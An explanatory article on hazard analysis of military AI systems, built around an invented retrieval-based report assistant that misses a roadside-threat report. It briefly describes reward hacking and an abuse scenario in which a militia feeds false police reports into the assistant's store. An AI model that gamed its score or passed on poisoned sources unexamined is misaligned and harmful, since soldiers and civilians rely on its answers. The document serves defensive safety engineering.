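# Pre-deployment hazard analysis of defence AI systems using user stories and scenarios

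## What the analysis is for and when it is done

Pre-deployment hazard analysis means working out how a system could lead to harm before anyone depends on it. One version, for military AI systems, starts from the people who will use them. A team writes down what each person will do with the system, draws the steps of the task in order, and asks at each step how harm could arise. The findings shape the system's design, its safeguards and the tests it must pass.

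In an invented example, a brigade intelligence analyst uses a report assistant, a language model that retrieves documents from a chosen store and answers from them (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG-LLM). The store holds patrol reports, drone summaries and messages from the local police. One evening the analyst asks whether Route Amber is safe for a supply convoy at dawn. The assistant retrieves five reports, none describing a threat, and answers that there has been no hostile activity on the route for nine days. A sixth report in the store describes two men digging beside a culvert the night before, but the retrieval step missed it because the patrol had named the nearest village instead of the route. The analyst reads a fluent answer that cites five sources and tells the convoy commander that the road is clear.

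A loss is an outcome the people responsible will not accept, such as a failed mission, a leaked secret or, in this case, the death of soldiers in the convoy. A hazard is a state of the system that, under some conditions, leads to a loss. Here, the hazard is an analyst holding an incomplete answer that looks complete. On most mornings that would do no damage, because there is no bomb in the culvert or the commander picks another road. Safety engineers distinguish hazards from losses because a design team has some control over the answer but very little over the bomb.

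To find such a hazard in advance, the team first writes a user story, which is one sentence saying who wants to do what with the system and why: "As a brigade intelligence analyst, I want to question the report store about a route so that I can advise convoy commanders whether to use it." The team then draws an activity diagram, which shows the steps of the task in order and who or what performs each. In this case, the analyst asks a question, the assistant retrieves reports and writes an answer, the analyst checks it and briefs the commander, and the commander decides whether to use the route. The example of the village name and the missing report is a hazard scenario, a short account of how a hazard arises and leads to harm in a particular use. The team can address it with a guardrail, a technical or procedural measure that prevents a hazard, or detects or corrects it before harm follows.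 For example, the assistant could list every recent report from within two kilometres of the route, including those it did not use.

### Who sits at the table and what they produce

The analysis is a tabletop exercise in which people talk through a task using documents and diagrams. They do not need a running system, so they can begin while the software is still a proposal.

Future users attend because they know how the work is done in practice. Mission experts know the military task and can judge the consequences of an error, while AI engineers know how retrieval and text generation fail. Testers ask how to provoke a given hazard and measure the result. Safety staff connect the findings to the programme's formal safety work, and legal staff can identify uses that need special authority and decisions that a person must make.

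The team's mix of expertise matters more than its size. In the convoy case, an engineer knows that retrieval depends on wording, and an analyst knows that patrols tend to name villages. Neither fact is alarming until someone puts the two together. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, a set of slides from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) divide the judgement similarly, with AI experts assessing how prevalent a hazard is likely to be, and users and mission experts then assessing its effect on the mission. They also include programme managers. They do not mention lawyers, but a team without one could spend its time on a use that the law or a commander's orders rule out.

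The analysis should produce design changes, guardrails and a test plan. For the report assistant, a design change might be to index reports by map position as well as by words. A guardrail might be the list of unused reports, with a rule that the analyst looks through it before advising on a convoy. In the test plan, testers would plant reports that identify a place by another name and count how often the assistant finds them.

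### Why ordinary software checks fall short

Software engineers usually establish that a program is safe by comparing it with a specification, a written statement of what it should do in particular situations. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a Naval Postgraduate School report, distinguishes verification, which compares the real program with its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification captures what the people concerned wanted. Both require a specification, but a learned model has only a partial one. Its developers choose a data set and a training objective, and its behaviour follows from those choices without anyone having written it down.

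Engineers could specify who may log in to the report assistant, which store it searches, how fast it replies, and that every answer must include its sources. They could not specify the correct answer to every question about every road, and the convoy depends on those answers. Kroll and Berzins see a partial remedy. Engineers can sometimes set bounds and show that any behaviour within them is safe, although the proof rests on assumptions that are hard to validate and may not stay true. Such bounds are better suited to outputs like a steering angle than to written answers like the assistant's.

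Navy safety engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam had found the same gap a year earlier in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), which works from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. Under the standard, engineers sort safety-significant software by how much control it has, from category 1 (autonomous) to category 4 (influential), then combine the category with the severity of the possible harm to determine how much checking the software needs. At the most demanding level, they must analyse the code itself, for instance with tests that exercise each condition in each decision the program makes. Such methods can't be applied to a trained model's behaviour, because it is stored in numerical weights. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that engineers probably could not complete the required checks on a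 learned function whose failure could be catastrophic. Until better techniques exist, they advise reducing the severity of the possible harm or giving the software less control.

An advisory tool still faces this difficulty even though a person makes the decision. On their reading of the standard, software that supplies safety-critical information, and whose failure could be catastrophic, can be placed in category 3 at best, which requires the second most demanding level of checking. A report assistant that controls nothing could therefore still face heavy requirements, and could face the heaviest if nobody had an independent way to check its answers.

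More testing does not easily fill the gap, because comprehensive testing of a complicated system depends on estimating results between test points. Someone who measures a truck's braking distance at 40 and 60 kilometres an hour can make a fair estimate for 50. But according to *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page of the Pentagon's developmental testing office, machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small variations in input, and testers have no underlying theory for making such estimates. For example, the assistant may retrieve different reports for "Is Route Amber safe at dawn?" and "Any threats on Amber tomorrow morning?", which an officer would treat as the same question.

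Testers also need a way of knowing the right output, which they call a test oracle. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) warns that with learned models it is often difficult to tell whether an output is correct, even for inputs similar to those in the development data. The convoy answer, for example, was accurate about all five reports, and only someone who knew of the sixth could have marked it wrong.

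Kroll and Berzins argue that relying on the analyst to catch mistakes discounts a large literature on human supervision of automated systems. Supervisors are often ineffective because they come to depend on the system, tire of its alarms, misread which mode it is in and lose skills through lack of practice. They think these problems are manageable if designers understand how they arise in the system at hand. The activity diagram should therefore show the analyst's check as another step that can fail.

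Hazard analysis avoids part of the specification problem because the team only has to name the outcomes that nobody will accept and trace how the task could lead to them, rather than define every right answer. A group of informed people can do this even when no one can write down the system's full behaviour.

### When the team meets

The first session belongs after someone has proposed a specific use and before developmental testing, which happens while engineers are still building the system and can change it cheaply. Without a proposed use there is little to analyse, since the same language model carries different hazards when a clerk uses it to summarise leave requests than when an analyst uses it to judge convoy routes. The team meets again before deployment, when it can replace its early guesses with what testers and users have seen. Operational testing, which the Department of Defense's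 *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers separately, examines the system under realistic conditions of use, but design errors found that late are expensive to fix.

The February 2025 guidebook contains the Department of Defense's fullest case for starting the analysis early. Time, money, expertise and infrastructure all limit operational testing, so testers cannot cover every condition in which a unit might use the system. They also cannot easily predict which conditions will make it fail. The Department therefore recommends identifying the design elements that matter most to the capability and that operational conditions are most likely to strain, and examining them while the design can still be changed. Identifying these elements requires knowledge of both the technology and the mission.

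In the department's view, three areas deserve early attention. The first is the concept of employment, the plan for how a force will use the system. If testers explore this plan alongside early versions of the design, the programme can adjust either one when problems appear. The second is the relation between average and worst-case behaviour. In learned systems, tuning for a better average can make the rare bad case worse, and how much the rare case matters depends on the mission. An assistant that handles ninety-nine route questions well may still be unacceptable if it handles the hundredth badly. The third is reward hacking, in which training improves a score that no longer reflects the real goal. The department compares this to an office that rewards staff for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy forms as a result.

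Contracts are another reason to do the analysis early. The contract has to provide access to the contractor's training data and to diagnostic records of how a model reached its outputs, and the contractor may regard both as intellectual property. If a team realises only a month before fielding that it needs a log of the reports that retrieval rejected, it may find that the contract does not cover one.

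The department supports this case with reasoning and an analogy with hardware programmes, but cites no comparison between projects that involved testers early and projects that did not. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a review that offers some outside support, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO found that leading companies that bring complex products to market quickly involve testers early and get continuous feedback from users. It found both practices largely missing from Pentagon policy for the acquisition routes that account for most spending on weapon systems. The department accepted seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations in full and five in part. It rejected a recommendation to formalise continuing user input in the Navy's test plans, and the Navy replied that its policy already directs programmes to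 work with fleet operators.

A weakness of early analysis is that it describes a system nobody has built yet. A model's performance also changes each time developers retrain it, as the Department of Defense notes, and they generally cannot predict how or by how much. Findings from the first session are therefore best treated as hypotheses, and one purpose of the second session is to reject some of them.

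Time is a harder constraint. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, describes a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 under which the department must adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and a board may waive testing requirements that are not in statute. A tabletop session can fit this schedule because the team can write its user stories before the model arrives, but the tests that come out of the session still take time.

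It is unclear how many programmes now do any analysis of this kind. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) reports 378 AI uses across the department as of February 2026. GAO also surveyed officials from ten projects, and six of the ten said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This does not show how the six teams looked for risks, or whether the other four found none or had not yet looked. Some of the projects were at an early stage.

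The guidebook does not appear to have been revised. In the first release, the department left generative AI and a fuller account of the testers' part in risk management and safety engineering to later releases. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a June 2025 webinar at the Institute for Defense Analyses, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) announced plans for a second edition with material on both. In September the office published a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). On its undated web page about AI testing, the Department of Defense acknowledges that formally approved policy is not yet available and refers readers to the AI guidebook in the meantime. This leaves a gap in the guidance for tools like the report assistant, which is generative AI.

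### Where the method comes from

The oldest strand is military system safety, the tradition behind MIL-STD-882E. When Nagy and Sivapragasam applied it to learned software in 2021, they found no guidance on how to do so and invented an example programme to work through. In it, two robots carry hazardous packages through a town to one recipient, and delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophe. They first made a table of everyone with a stake in the system, from the safety engineer to the eventual victim, listing what each wants and what loss each fears. The warfighter, for example, assumes that the system is safe and does not know how little rigour supports that assumption. Because the table records who the people are and what they want, it is already close to a set of user stories.

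User stories come from agile software development, in which teams build in short cycles and revise the product with its users. Programmers adopted them in the late 1990s to replace long requirements documents. A user story describes success, so a safety team has to ask what happens when the user gets something other than what the story describes.

The team can borrow from STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) for that. STPA is a four-step method that looks for hazards in the interactions between people, software and equipment. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it in response to accidents in which no part had broken. No part broke in the convoy case either. The retrieval step returned the closest matches and the model summarised them faithfully, so an engineer looking only for broken components would have passed both.

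MITRE combined these strands for the Pentagon's developmental testing office. Pomales (2023) had presented earlier work for that office on planning AI tests proactively. The slides on hazard analysis followed in September 2025 at a Washington workshop that the US Army's Armaments Center and a university-affiliated research centre sponsored. More than 250 people attended in person or online, according to the Systems Engineering Research Center's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026).

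Charnetzki and Pomales combine STPA with model-based systems engineering, in which linked diagrams replace much of the written documentation. They write user stories for a RAG-LLM and star each step of the activity diagram that a person performs with its help, so that the team can concentrate on those steps. They take this approach because even experts struggle to list hazards from a blank page, long lists soon overwhelm the users and managers who have to rank them, and many published catalogues of AI risk define hazards in terms that testers cannot turn into a test. To address these problems, they provide a general model of how hazards arise in such systems and six ready-made scenarios that a programme can adapt.

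The evidence for the combination is thin so far. The worked case is a fictional intelligence task presented as business intelligence, with a user who wants to spot trends among competitors. The paper reports no results from a fielded system, and the method was still being piloted when it was presented.

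## Describing the intended use in user stories and activity diagrams

A user story has the form "As a ..., I want ..., so that ...". In a hazard analysis, its three parts help the team work out who might miss an error, what the AI could get wrong and how serious the consequences would be.

The role in a user story establishes the user's skill and access. A brigade intelligence analyst who reads patrol reports every day may notice that an answer about a road has less detail than usual. A clerk covering the night shift probably would not, so the same answer is more dangerous when the clerk receives it. Access matters because an analyst can check a summary of police messages against the originals only if they can open them.

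The wish in a user story states the AI's function, and its verb matters most. Software that finds reports can miss one, software that summarises them can also leave out the one important sentence in a report it found, and software that recommends a route takes over part of the analyst's judgement. If developers change "find" to "recommend" late in a project, the team has new hazards to analyse.

The purpose determines how serious an error is. A mistake about last month's patrols in a newsletter leads to a correction, while the same mistake in advice to a convoy commander can kill people. The purpose usually also implies a deadline, which limits how much the user will check.

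### MITRE's two stories and starred diagram

Charnetzki and Pomales wrote their two user stories for an intelligence application with two stages. In processing and exploitation, staff decrypt, translate and filter raw data. In analysis and production, analysts judge how reliable and relevant the material is, then write assessments and forecasts. The business analogue keeps real intelligence tasks out of public slides.

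Both stories concern a subject matter expert on business development. In one, the expert wants to use data sources the expert has chosen to identify industry trends and patterns in competitors' activities, and then recommend to a supervisor how to respond. In the other, the expert wants to give senior leaders quick, concise and accurate answers to their questions so that they can respond to market changes.

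The user in both stories is an expert, but the hazards differ. An expert looking for trends may overlook a gap in the sources, because the person who left the gap is also checking the answer. An expert answering a senior leader has to be quick, concise and accurate, but a short answer has little room for caveats and a quick one leaves little time for checking. In both stories, someone else acts on the result and may not have seen the system.

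Charnetzki and Pomales then star the steps in the activity diagram that involve the AI. For each starred step, the team asks what could go wrong in this particular use and plans a test for it. The unstarred steps stay in the diagram because they show where a bad output goes next and who could stop it. An activity diagram shows the order of the work, whereas the control structure that STPA analysts draw shows who directs whom and what feedback they receive.

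### Interview questions to ask before writing

A team can write clear user stories about work it has misunderstood. One safeguard is the structured interview in *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), which MITRE published a year before the slides and which Charnetzki and Pomales cite among the sources for their hazard model. The interview has four phases. The first, UNDERSTAND, covers the problem, the proposed system and its expected effects, and the later phases collect concerns and rate risks. MITRE staff interview a stakeholder, meaning the person who has brought them concerns about an AI project. Beforehand, they email some of the questions, gather documents and partly fill in a description of the use, so they can spend the meeting on whatever is still unclear.

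The phase has eight steps. In four of them, the stakeholder only classifies the system, choosing its sector, application area, level of maturity and type of algorithm from lists. MITRE wants these labels so that it can find similar past cases in a repository, which was still only planned in 2024. The other four steps cover the mission problem, the workflow, the human touchpoints and the expected effects. The interviewer restates each answer in these four steps, using the stakeholder's own words where possible, and the stakeholder confirms or corrects it.

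For the mission problem, the interviewer asks what the system is meant to achieve. Ward and colleagues advise steering the stakeholder towards ends and away from means. In the invented example, the brigade's intelligence officer might begin with "We need something to search our reports", which is a means. After another question, the interviewer restates the problem as the brigade receiving more reports than its analysts can read. The officer replies that the analysts can read them all, but not in the twenty minutes between a commander's question and a convoy's departure. The team learns of this deadline only because the interviewer stated the misunderstanding aloud.

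The answer to the workflow question should instead list concrete steps and explain how each supports the task. MITRE's form has room for three to six steps, which is enough for an outline but probably too few for a hazard analysis of the report assistant. Retrieval and writing would end up in a single step, "the assistant answers", even though only retrieval went wrong in the convoy case.

For human touchpoints, the interviewer asks where people are "in", "on" or "out" of the loop, and how far the people and the AI depend on each other's work. A person in the loop must act before the process continues, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person out of the loop does neither. The intelligence officer replies that an analyst checks every answer. When the interviewer restates this, the officer concedes that on a busy night the analyst checks only the surprising ones. An answer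 that reports no threat would not be surprising, so it would go to the commander unchecked.

The question about expected effects is what will happen if everything goes right. Answers can be narrow, such as 95 per cent accuracy in classifying images, or broad, such as fewer deaths. Ward and colleagues also include drawbacks that people already foresee, such as extra training. The team can use each answer to look for hazards. For example, if the brigade expects to get an answer in two minutes instead of an hour, the team can ask what the analyst used to notice during that hour.

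Restating a stakeholder's answer exposes the interviewer's misunderstandings but does little to expose the stakeholder's. The stakeholder may be a programme manager who has never done the analyst's job. When the interviewer asks, near the end of the protocol, whether the end user might have different concerns, the stakeholder may only be guessing. A team writing user stories should put the same four questions to an analyst.

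### The report assistant in two stories and ten steps

With those answers, the team can write two stories for the invented report assistant:

- Route summary: "As a brigade intelligence analyst, I want a summary of the last 72 hours of reports on a route so that I can advise the convoy commander whether to use it."
- Quick answer: "As a brigade intelligence analyst, I want to answer a commander's question within five minutes so that the commander can decide before the convoy leaves."

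The route summary is narrower than the team's original story, in which the analyst wanted to question the report store about a route. Testers can check whether the summary covers 72 hours, but the limit also creates a hazard. A summary written on Friday morning would leave out a report from Monday of men digging beside the road. The team should record who chose the 72-hour limit and why.

In the quick answer, the commander may ask about a bridge, a village or a named man, and the store may contain nothing useful. The team has written "within five minutes" instead of "quickly" so that an analyst can judge whether that is long enough to open and read five reports.

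The steps of the route summary are as follows, with a star for each step that the AI performs.

| Step | Who or what | Activity | AI step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data manager | Loads reports into the store and sets who can see them | |
| 2 | Convoy commander | Asks whether Route Amber is safe at dawn | |
| 3 | Analyst | Types a request naming the route and the period | |
| 4 | Assistant | Searches the store and retrieves reports | ★ |
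| 5 | Assistant | Writes a summary and cites its sources | ★ |
| 6 | Analyst | Opens the sources and checks the summary | |
| 7 | Analyst | Accepts the summary, corrects it, asks again or searches by hand | |
| 8 | Analyst | Briefs the commander | |
| 9 | Convoy commander | Decides whether to use the route | |
| 10 | Drivers | Take the chosen route | |

Retrieval and writing have separate stars so that testers can tell which of them failed. The quick answer follows the same steps under more pressure. If the commander is waiting on the radio, the analyst may give the briefing first and check the sources afterwards, putting step 8 before step 6. The team should draw that version too, since it shows how the task would run in bad conditions.

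The team can also mark where work passes between a person and the machine. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give each performer a separate lane, or swimlane, in the diagram. They examine every arrow that crosses between a human lane and a machine lane, because there one side has to take in what the other has produced. The route summary has one such arrow from step 3 to step 4, where the analyst's "Route Amber" fails to match a report that uses a village name. Another runs from step 5 to step 6, where the analyst sees five sources and no sign of a sixth report.

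Larwood and colleagues concentrate on failures between people and machines and leave purely human ones to established methods. They would therefore not mark the arrow from the analyst to the commander, although the commander hears that the road is clear without seeing the sources. For an advisory tool, it makes sense to mark this arrow as well.

### Faults and their signs

If the analyst's story ended "so that I have better situational awareness", it would be too vague to help the team. A purpose is too vague if nobody can name the loss that would follow from a wrong answer, or if the same words would suit every other system in the headquarters. Someone should ask the user, "What do you do next with the answer?" The analyst would reply that they tell the convoy whether to go.

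A diagram that shows only the successful path has no branches. At every starred step, the team should look for one branch for a bad output and another for no output. If no report from the last 72 hours mentions Route Amber, the assistant might return a plain notice to that effect or a reassuring paragraph based on older reports. Someone has to decide which it should do, and a diagram without the branch doesn't show that this decision is needed.

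If the diagram stops when an answer appears on the screen, it probably leaves out someone who uses the answer later. The commander hears a spoken version of the summary, and the drivers hear only the name of the road. The text may also travel further than planned. Another headquarters might copy the summary into its own report, which then enters the store. The following week, the assistant could retrieve that report and cite it as a second source for its own earlier answer.

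User stories written without users often sound like a sales brochure, for example "I want to leverage semantic search across multi-source holdings". Other signs that users were not involved are that the activity diagram matches the official procedure exactly, or that nobody in the room may know how long each step takes. One remedy is to have a user describe the last time they did the task, including the interruptions, and to base the diagram on that account instead of the procedure.

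A set of stories can also leave out misuse. Every role in such a set belongs to an authorised person with good intentions, and every wish is one the designers would welcome.

### Misuse stories

A misuse story has the same form as a user story, but describes a role, wish or purpose that the designers did not intend. Software security engineers write similar accounts, called misuse cases or abuse cases.

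A team can ask, as Larwood and colleagues do, whether the person who receives the AI's output intends to use it as the designer intended. They sort the answers into use, misuse, abuse and disuse. Their worked example is an invented tool that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. It draws on a real case from December 2023, in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the controller cannot understand the tool's recommendation in time, and following it anyway counts as misuse. A controller who has seen this happen repeatedly may start to ignore the tool, which counts as disuse. Larwood and colleagues give no example of abuse, but deliberate harm would fit the label.

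For the invented report assistant, the team might write:

- Misuse: "As an analyst at the end of a night shift, I want to paste the summary into the briefing unread so that I can finish on time."
- Misuse: "As a targeting officer, I want to know which house the two men with shovels came from so that I can propose a raid."
- Abuse: "As a soldier in the pay of a militia, I want a list of roads that nobody has patrolled this week so that the militia knows where to dig."
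- Abuse: "As a militia commander, I want the local police to report that Route Amber is quiet so that the convoy takes it."
- Disuse: "As an analyst whom the assistant has misled twice, I want to read the reports by hand so that I do not have to defend its answers."

These stories affect different parts of the diagram. The tired analyst skips step 6. The targeting officer enters at step 3 with a valid login and asks a question the store may be able to answer, although nobody has approved the assistant for choosing targets. The corrupt soldier also enters at step 3 and asks for a list of roads that an honest planner might request too. The militia commander never uses the assistant but affects it through the police messages that the data manager loads at step 1. A team that listed only people with logins would overlook this route.

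In the disuse story, the least alarming of the five, the analyst reads the reports, just as before the assistant existed. But if the brigade has since cut the time or staff for that work, the analyst may not finish before the convoy leaves.

When writing these stories, the team first needs to see which steps they affect, and it can judge their likelihood later. The stories should cover honest people in a hurry as well as spies. Charnetzki and Pomales point out that users can cause hazards by accident because a RAG-LLM is so open-ended, and that its flexibility also helps malicious users.

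### European, Dutch and American formats

Many defence organisations describe how they will use an AI system in use cases, a term that can cover very different amounts of work. GAO defines a use case as a specific scenario in which someone uses AI, and gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's flagship project for detecting and identifying objects in images and video. A project of that size would need many user stories, because different people use it for different tasks.

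An annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) contains nine use cases, ranging from aerial refuelling to cyber defence. Each includes a description, the likely effects (most of them coded as risks or opportunities) and a list of the people involved. The agency also labels each case tactical, operational or strategic. The label indicates how quickly events unfold, with tactical cases taking place on a short time scale.

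Of the nine, the one closest to the report assistant concerns decisions in operations that span land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. But it covers gathering sensor data, extracting information about an adversary and matching weapons to threats, which is too much for one activity diagram.

Another of the agency's use cases is more helpful for hazard analysis because it begins with a failure. A network of radars, cameras and audio sensors monitors a nation's airspace, and some of the sensors drop out. Operators who have come to rely on the network must reconstruct the situation by talking to one another. The extra time this takes may make casualties and mission failure more likely. The agency's working group wants operators to train both with and without the network, and to practise different combinations of failure. A brigade could write a similar use case in which the report assistant is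 offline.

The list of people involved in that case includes allied, neutral and opposing people whom the AI affects. A user story has no place for them unless the team adds one. In the convoy example, these people would include the villagers who live beside the culvert.

*A Socio‑Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life‑Cycles*, by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO, describes use through a scenario, a short narrative of one situation. In their view, a scenario should be operationally relevant, capture the complexity of defence operations and show a clear need for AI. In their scenario, an urban base has been attacked for months with car bombs disguised as civilian traffic. The base commander authorises remotely activated guns, which can fire automatically within a set zone after a guard has given the order. People from the base cannot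 always stay out of that zone, so the main hazard is harm to bystanders. The guard may also mistake a civilian car for an attacker's, or the reverse.

A user story for the guard would begin with the order to fire. By then the military organisation has decided to use such guns, and the commander has approved their installation and the zone. The TNO scenario includes these earlier decisions, which determine much of the danger. Heijnen and colleagues also point out that discussions of responsible AI often neglect the period between development and operation, when someone must adapt the system to a particular deployment. For the report assistant, that work includes loading the store and setting access, so the diagram begins with the data manager instead of the commander's question.

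Heijnen and colleagues give a further reason for using narratives, which is that people often judge right and wrong by instinct and struggle to put their values into words. They suggest, without having tested it, that scenarios, short vignettes and simulations might help. They call their own scenario small and simplified, and it lacks the step-by-step detail that testers need. A scenario therefore works best as the setting for an activity diagram.

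The Responsible AI Toolkit from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) uses a list of questions to describe the intended use. The toolkit begins with an intake stage, before a team starts design work. In CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the use-case questions start with the root cause of the problem and the project's goals. The team then describes how AI supports the mission and which parts of the workflow are critical. Later questions cover the limits of intended use, how the team will detect misuse, and when a person must approve an automated decision.

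The team must also record whether several AI tools will interact. This matters for the report assistant because the drone summaries in its store might come from another model, whose mistakes would then look like source material. The toolkit's questions about stakeholders also cover people two or three steps removed from the project, which could help a team find a downstream reader it has missed. If the team cannot reach a group, it looks for someone who can represent that group's view.

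The questions cover more than a user story does, but a team can answer some of them too easily. If a team is asked whether it has identified the limits of intended use and answers "yes", a tester learns nothing. If the team must also supply a user story on one side of each limit and a misuse story on the other, the answer becomes specific enough to check.

The toolkit remains available, but it is not mandatory. In early 2026, CDAO described it as a self-evaluation resource and a "minimum viable product" that the office would keep updating. The six responsible-AI tenets behind the Pentagon's approach have a similar status. KJZZ reported that Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told reporters the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. In GAO's survey of ten projects, four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.

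Keeping the toolkit up to date may be difficult. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, refocused the office on speeding up AI projects, starting with seven priorities.

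Under the toolkit, teams look up the relevant rules during intake in Gamechanger, a database of defence policy. This step may already be out of date, because CDAO announced that it would close Gamechanger on 26 June 2026 and move policy searches to GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform. Teams should check where the current rules are before relying on this step. The use-case questions do not depend on the database, so a team can copy them into its own session.

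## Finding hazards step by step along the diagram

User stories and an activity diagram describe how a task should run. STPA gives the team an order in which to look for the ways it could go wrong. In their handbook for practitioners, Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide the work into four steps:

1. Name the losses and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, and what feedback returns.
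3. Find the control actions that would be unsafe, and the circumstances that would make them so.
4. Explain how each unsafe action could come about.

Each entry refers to an earlier one, so a reader can trace a cause in step 4 back to a loss in step 1. Teams also work backwards to check the hazard list. If they find a dangerous action in step 3 that matches no listed hazard, they have probably missed a hazard.

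### Losses, hazards and constraints

The team asks everyone with a stake in the system what they value, and turns each answer into a loss. Losses should not mention components or causes. "Faulty retrieval" does not belong on the list, because it is one way of arriving at a loss. For the invented convoy, three losses are enough to begin with:

- L-1: Soldiers or civilians die or are injured.
- L-2: The convoy does not deliver its supplies in time.
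- L-3: An enemy learns where the brigade patrols.

A hazard has to pass three tests. It must describe a state of the whole system, it must lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings, and it must be a state that the designers never want. "Aircraft in flight" passes the first two tests and fails the third, since nobody builds an aircraft to keep it on the ground. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. They suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. The brigade's team might write:

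- H-1: A convoy is on a road where a unit has reported a threat that the convoy commander has not weighed [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: A convoy with urgent supplies is still waiting for a route after its departure time [L-2].
- H-3: Someone without authority has a summary of patrol reports [L-3].

These hazards are broader than an analyst holding an incomplete answer that looks complete, which was the right hazard for a system consisting of the assistant and its user. Once the team includes the convoy commander in the system, the analyst's incomplete answer becomes one of several possible causes of H-1. The team should choose the system's boundary deliberately and include whatever its members have some power to change. That includes the briefing, since the brigade can change its briefing rules, but not the man with the shovel, whose actions the team can't change.

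Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy. From H-1, the team gets "No convoy may be on a road where a unit has reported a threat that the commander has not weighed." A second kind of constraint covers what must happen if the hazard arises anyway, such as "If a convoy is already on such a road, someone must notice and warn it." Neither constraint specifies a technical solution. Leveson and Thomas want to leave the solution open at this stage, because choosing early can make the team overlook a better one.

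### From activity diagram to control diagram

In a control diagram, the controller with the most authority goes at the top. Downward arrows are control actions, the commands or decisions a controller uses to direct something else. Upward arrows are feedback, and sideways arrows carry other information.

To turn the activity diagram into a control diagram, the team first lists everyone and everything that performs a step, then arranges them by who has authority over whom. Next, it asks how each step affects someone or something else. The analyst's typed request directs the assistant, so its arrow points down. The summary that comes back is feedback. The commander's question to the analyst prompts a response without giving the commander control of the analyst's work, so the team can draw it as a sideways arrow. Leveson and Thomas make the same distinction for a pilot who declares an emergency.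 Air traffic controllers must respond, but the pilot has not taken charge of the airspace.

The analyst's advice is harder to classify because the commander can overrule it. It still counts as a control action in this invented brigade, because standing orders forbid a convoy to leave before an analyst has advised on the route. A team that drew the advice as feedback would lose little, because in step 4 it would ask what happens when that feedback is missing or late.

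| Controller | Directs | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer | Analyst | Sets the rule for checking summaries | Occasional spot checks |
| Data manager | Report store | Loads new reports at noon each day and sets access | Number of files loaded |
| Analyst | Assistant | Requests a summary for a route and period | The summary and the reports it cites |
| Analyst | Convoy commander | Advises for or against a route | None |
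| Convoy commander | Drivers | Orders a route | Radio reports from the road |

The team then asks what each controller must believe to do its job, and what feedback would keep that belief accurate. STPA practitioners call this set of beliefs a process model, or a mental model when the controller is a person. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's brake controller has to release and reapply the brakes during a skid, so it needs to detect skidding, which it can do from wheel speeds. The analyst needs to know whether anyone has reported a threat on Route Amber. The assistant returns only the reports it has cited, so the analyst cannot see from them what else is in the store.

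Drawing the diagram can expose a flaw before the formal search begins. In this diagram, no information goes back from the commander to the analyst. If a convoy meets trouble on a road that the analyst called clear, the analyst may never hear about it and so will trust the next summary just as much.

The diagram does not need to be complete. Step 3 can start with just one controller, one control action and one thing to control. Leveson and Thomas recommend beginning with a coarse drawing and adding detail where the analysis needs it. The team therefore does not have to draw a box for each of the ten steps of the route summary, and can keep the assistant as a single box until step 4, when the team has to separate retrieval from writing.

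### Four ways for advice to be unsafe

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. There are four kinds:

- The controller does not give the control action when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it is harmful.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order.
- The controller stops it too soon or applies it too long.

The last kind applies only to actions with a duration, such as braking. Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete. The second includes actions that are altogether wrong in their context, as well as those that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction.

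The analyst's advice has a duration because the commander may rely on it until the analyst withdraws it. All four kinds therefore apply, and each produces at least one entry for the invented case:

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The analyst gives no advice before departure when a patrol has reported digging on Route Amber. | H-1 |
| Given when harmful | The analyst advises using Route Amber when a patrol reported digging beside its culvert the night before. | H-1 |
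| Too early, too late or out of order | The analyst advises against Route Amber after the convoy has passed the last turning onto another road, when there is a reported threat ahead. | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The analyst leaves the advice to use Route Amber in force after a patrol has reported digging there. | H-1 |

There may be several entries of one kind. For example, the analyst could advise against a usable road when the supplies are urgently needed, which leads to H-2. A team that recorded only false reassurance might design an assistant that warns about every road.

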